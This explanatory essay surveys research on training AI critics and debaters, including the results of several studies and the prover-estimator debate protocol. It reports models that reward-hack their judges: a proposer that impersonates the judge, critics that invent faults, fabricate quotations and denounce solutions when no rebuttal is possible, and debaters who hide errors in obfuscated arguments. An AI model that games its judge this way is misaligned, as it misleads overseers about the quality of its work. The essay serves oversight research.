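Most of the AI challengers described so far were general-purpose models following instructions to criticise or debate. The inventors of debate, however, intended it for training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. A challenger trained this way is rewarded for any objection that convinces the judge, whether the bug it describes is real or invented. It therefore learns to use whatever arguments convince the judge, including unsound ones.

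A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes without doing the task any better. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 60 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.70. After more training, the model still solves 70 problems but has learned to sound certain, and the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.93, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the model had improved.

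A critic could point out errors that the proposer has learned to hide, or it could also learn to fool the judge. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success, with debaters assigned to defend opposite answers to a question about a story. But model developers mainly want to know whether a model's own answers get better.

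### Adding a critic to training

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Training repeated these steps:

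1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Six votes for the proposer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
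5. The training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely in each role.

The researchers compared this with training that had a judge but no critic, and with training that took its rewards directly from the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

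The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, which is only two percentage points. Its larger benefit was that accuracy levelled off after peaking, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising. Developers could avoid that fall by stopping training at the peak, but they need an answer key to find the peak, and if they had one they wouldn't need a judge.

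The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the 100-problem example, the coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.25 as the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Without a critic, the real judge's coefficient declined steadily.

Without a critic, the proposer learned a crude trick. It added comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge or the critic.

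The comparison isn't quite even. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so these settings may account for some of the steadiness. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the proposer behaved so differently.

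### What the critic learned

The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a correct solution wins almost no votes and the reward overrode the instructions. The reward also overrode the instructions of a proposer that the researchers had told to give wrong answers. At first the proposer obeyed, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. It then learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

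In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A 150-word limit prevented this. It leaves plenty of room to report that a program fails on "3 3", but may not leave enough to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof.

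A short critique can also be dishonest. The critics used bold type and capitals, and insisted that trivial faults were catastrophic. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply then raised the weaker judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from the reply, much as rebuttals added little when Elasky and colleagues tested untrained debaters.

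The DeepMind team can tolerate a lying critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. The critic serves its purpose if the pressure makes the proposer more accurate. But when someone is deciding whether to run an AI's program, a false objection may lead them to throw away good code. A critic that works well in training could therefore be a poor adviser afterwards.

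A further experiment suggests that the critic's main difficulty was persuading the judge. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

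### When the critic fools the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems and found that the critics exploited the judge. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not they had found an error. In a longer version of the debate, a critic would first call the solution correct and then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

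The proposer's accuracy rose anyway. This can happen because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. If a judge pressured by the challenger accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still score higher on average. But the same judge would be useless for deciding which solutions to use, because it would reject 80% of the right ones.

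*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference between the two studies mainly to problem difficulty. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). DeepMind's problems were harder, so its model had more to learn about both solving and criticising.

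Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, because DeepMind's critic also dominated the game on hard problems until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. They now expect critics to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. A varied panel of judges might help, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. Carro and colleagues mention this possibility but still call the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem.

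### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge then estimated how likely the solution was to be right for every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques.

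The researchers imitated a trained proposer by calculating what would happen if the proposer drew ten of its solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. To imitate a trained critic, they drew ten critiques and used the one that lowered the score most. This method, called best-of-N selection (here N is ten), reproduces the pressure to win without changing the model. The debaters' side, including 20 rebuttals to each critique, cost about $500 per question.

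Without a critic, selection made the judge more convinced by solutions to programming problems, even as those solutions became less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic raised accuracy on these problems and on formal mathematical proofs. But choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on either task or on ARC-AGI puzzles, the third type tested. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

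A stronger critic can improve accuracy only when an ordinary one leaves a wrong solution with the top score. Suppose an ordinary critique leaves a right solution with a score of 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.7, while the most damaging critiques lower these to 0.6 and 0.2. The gap is much wider, but the proposer submits the right solution either way. Gould and colleagues suggest that their questions may have been too easy for wrong solutions to come out on top often. Their estimates also became noisier as they selected critiques more stringently, so they could have missed a small benefit.

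In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, debate did no better than training without a critic when the critic did not learn alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection can only pick from solutions the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. A proposer in training can gradually discover a trick, such as posing as the judge, and use it on every problem. A fixed critic that misses the trick will keep missing it, while one that is also training may learn to spot it. An untrained critic may be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of ten answers.

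### What each challenger earns

The rewards differ for each kind of challenger, and so do the bad habits they encourage.

| Challenger | What it gains from | What it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Critic that must object | Votes against the answer | To invent faults in right answers |
| Critic that may agree | Taking the side the judge will take | To predict the judge, mistakes included |
| Debater with an assigned rival answer | The judge choosing that answer | To defend wrong answers |
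| Proposer that chooses its own rival answer | The judge preferring or approving that answer | To write what the judge likes |

Elasky and Nakasako have proposed a reward scheme for a critic that can agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues explain in a reply to a reader that the two compete for the reward when they disagree. When they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if they are wrong.

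The reply gives no amounts, so suppose every gain or loss is one point and the judge always rules correctly. Let p be the critic's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. On average, objecting earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and agreeing earns −p, so the critic does better by objecting whenever p is above one third. Without the penalty for agreeing with a wrong answer, it would object only when p is above one half. The penalty therefore encourages the critic to object to answers it only suspects are wrong.

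The scheme also gives the critic less reason to make false objections. Suppose the answer is right, and the judge would accept it if the critic agreed. A false objection that succeeds with probability f has an expected reward of 2f − 1, so it is worth making only if it would fool the judge more than half the time. For DeepMind's critic, any chance of winning a vote made a false objection worth trying. But a judge as easy to bully as the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment might well be fooled that often, and then the new scheme would fail too.

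Another risk is that the proposer and critic agree on a wrong answer, since neither loses anything if the judge doesn't notice. The reader who prompted the reply objected that letting the critic agree makes the procedure a more elaborate grader rather than a real debate, and that safety research needs to test opponents who are trying to win. The scheme is still a proposal, though Elasky and colleagues want to train models under both kinds of reward.

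The experiment with handwritten digits suggested that a debater with an assigned rival answer has less freedom to bluff. But when answers are assigned at random, the debater spends half its practice defending wrong ones, which is partly why Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose which answer to defend.

If each AI chooses its own answer, neither is forced to lie, but neither gains by examining the other's work, which is why Elasky and colleagues gave up dual-proposer debate. A developer could fix this by having the judge pick a winner. DeepMind tried something similar without debate, showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The researchers hoped that seeing a right solution would protect the judge from a wrong one, but the model learned to hack this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw a single solution.

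One likely reason is that a comparison always produces a winner. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the judge can only reward something other than correctness, such as style. With the two independent 70% solvers described earlier, 58% of pairs would be like this. The experiment was preliminary and neither solution came with criticism of the other, so a debate between rivals might still help. But the result suggests that adding a rival answer, by itself, is a poor defence against reward hacking.

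### Errors that nobody can find

A trained proposer might also learn to make its errors impossible to locate. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater in debates between people could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no fast general method for finding them is known. Alice splits the range that must contain the smaller factor into 100 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor.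 Her opponent, Bob, knows that exactly one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he has to pick one to attack, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

In the earlier debate about the number of primes up to 1,000, Bob could find the false half at every step. Here, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so even an expert who questioned her could not get her to reveal it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then must pick one of these claims and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can check. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she named the right direction.

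In the prime example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, though he is sure that one is false. Alice will probably choose a true claim, where Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing. To earn more, she would have to know where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, Bob can keep Alice's earnings low in this way without much more computing power than she has.

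However, Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps, slight doubt about each step can bring down the whole proof, and the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for arguments that survive small changes in these probabilities. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still does even if a tenth of all the studies are faulty. The protocol rejects arguments more fragile than this, including some correct ones, to avoid accepting false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case and not just on average.

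The proofs assume that both players are good at the game, but training may not make them so. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles on questions about long texts. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their starting model had only about a billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

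No experiment has tested whether obfuscation hurts critics or rival proposers more. An honest critic seems more exposed to it when the only way to win is to name the faulty step. Saunders and colleagues found a mild version of this difficulty, in which models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain why. A rival proposer can ignore the other side's argument and present a shorter one. If the original plan relies on 200 intertwined estimates, a plan with five may be easier to defend than any particular criticism of the original.

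A critic can also sometimes show that an answer is wrong without addressing the argument for it. The input "3 3" shows that the tree program is wrong however convincing its explanation is, and the quick test for primes does the same for Alice's 100 claims. Critics are therefore most at risk on tasks where no such test exists, such as judging a research plan. But on those tasks a dishonest rival is also more dangerous than a dishonest critic with a word limit, because the rival can submit a long, obfuscated case. The judge would then have two arguments to work through, and the honest side might be unable to find the flaw in either the rival's answer or its defence.
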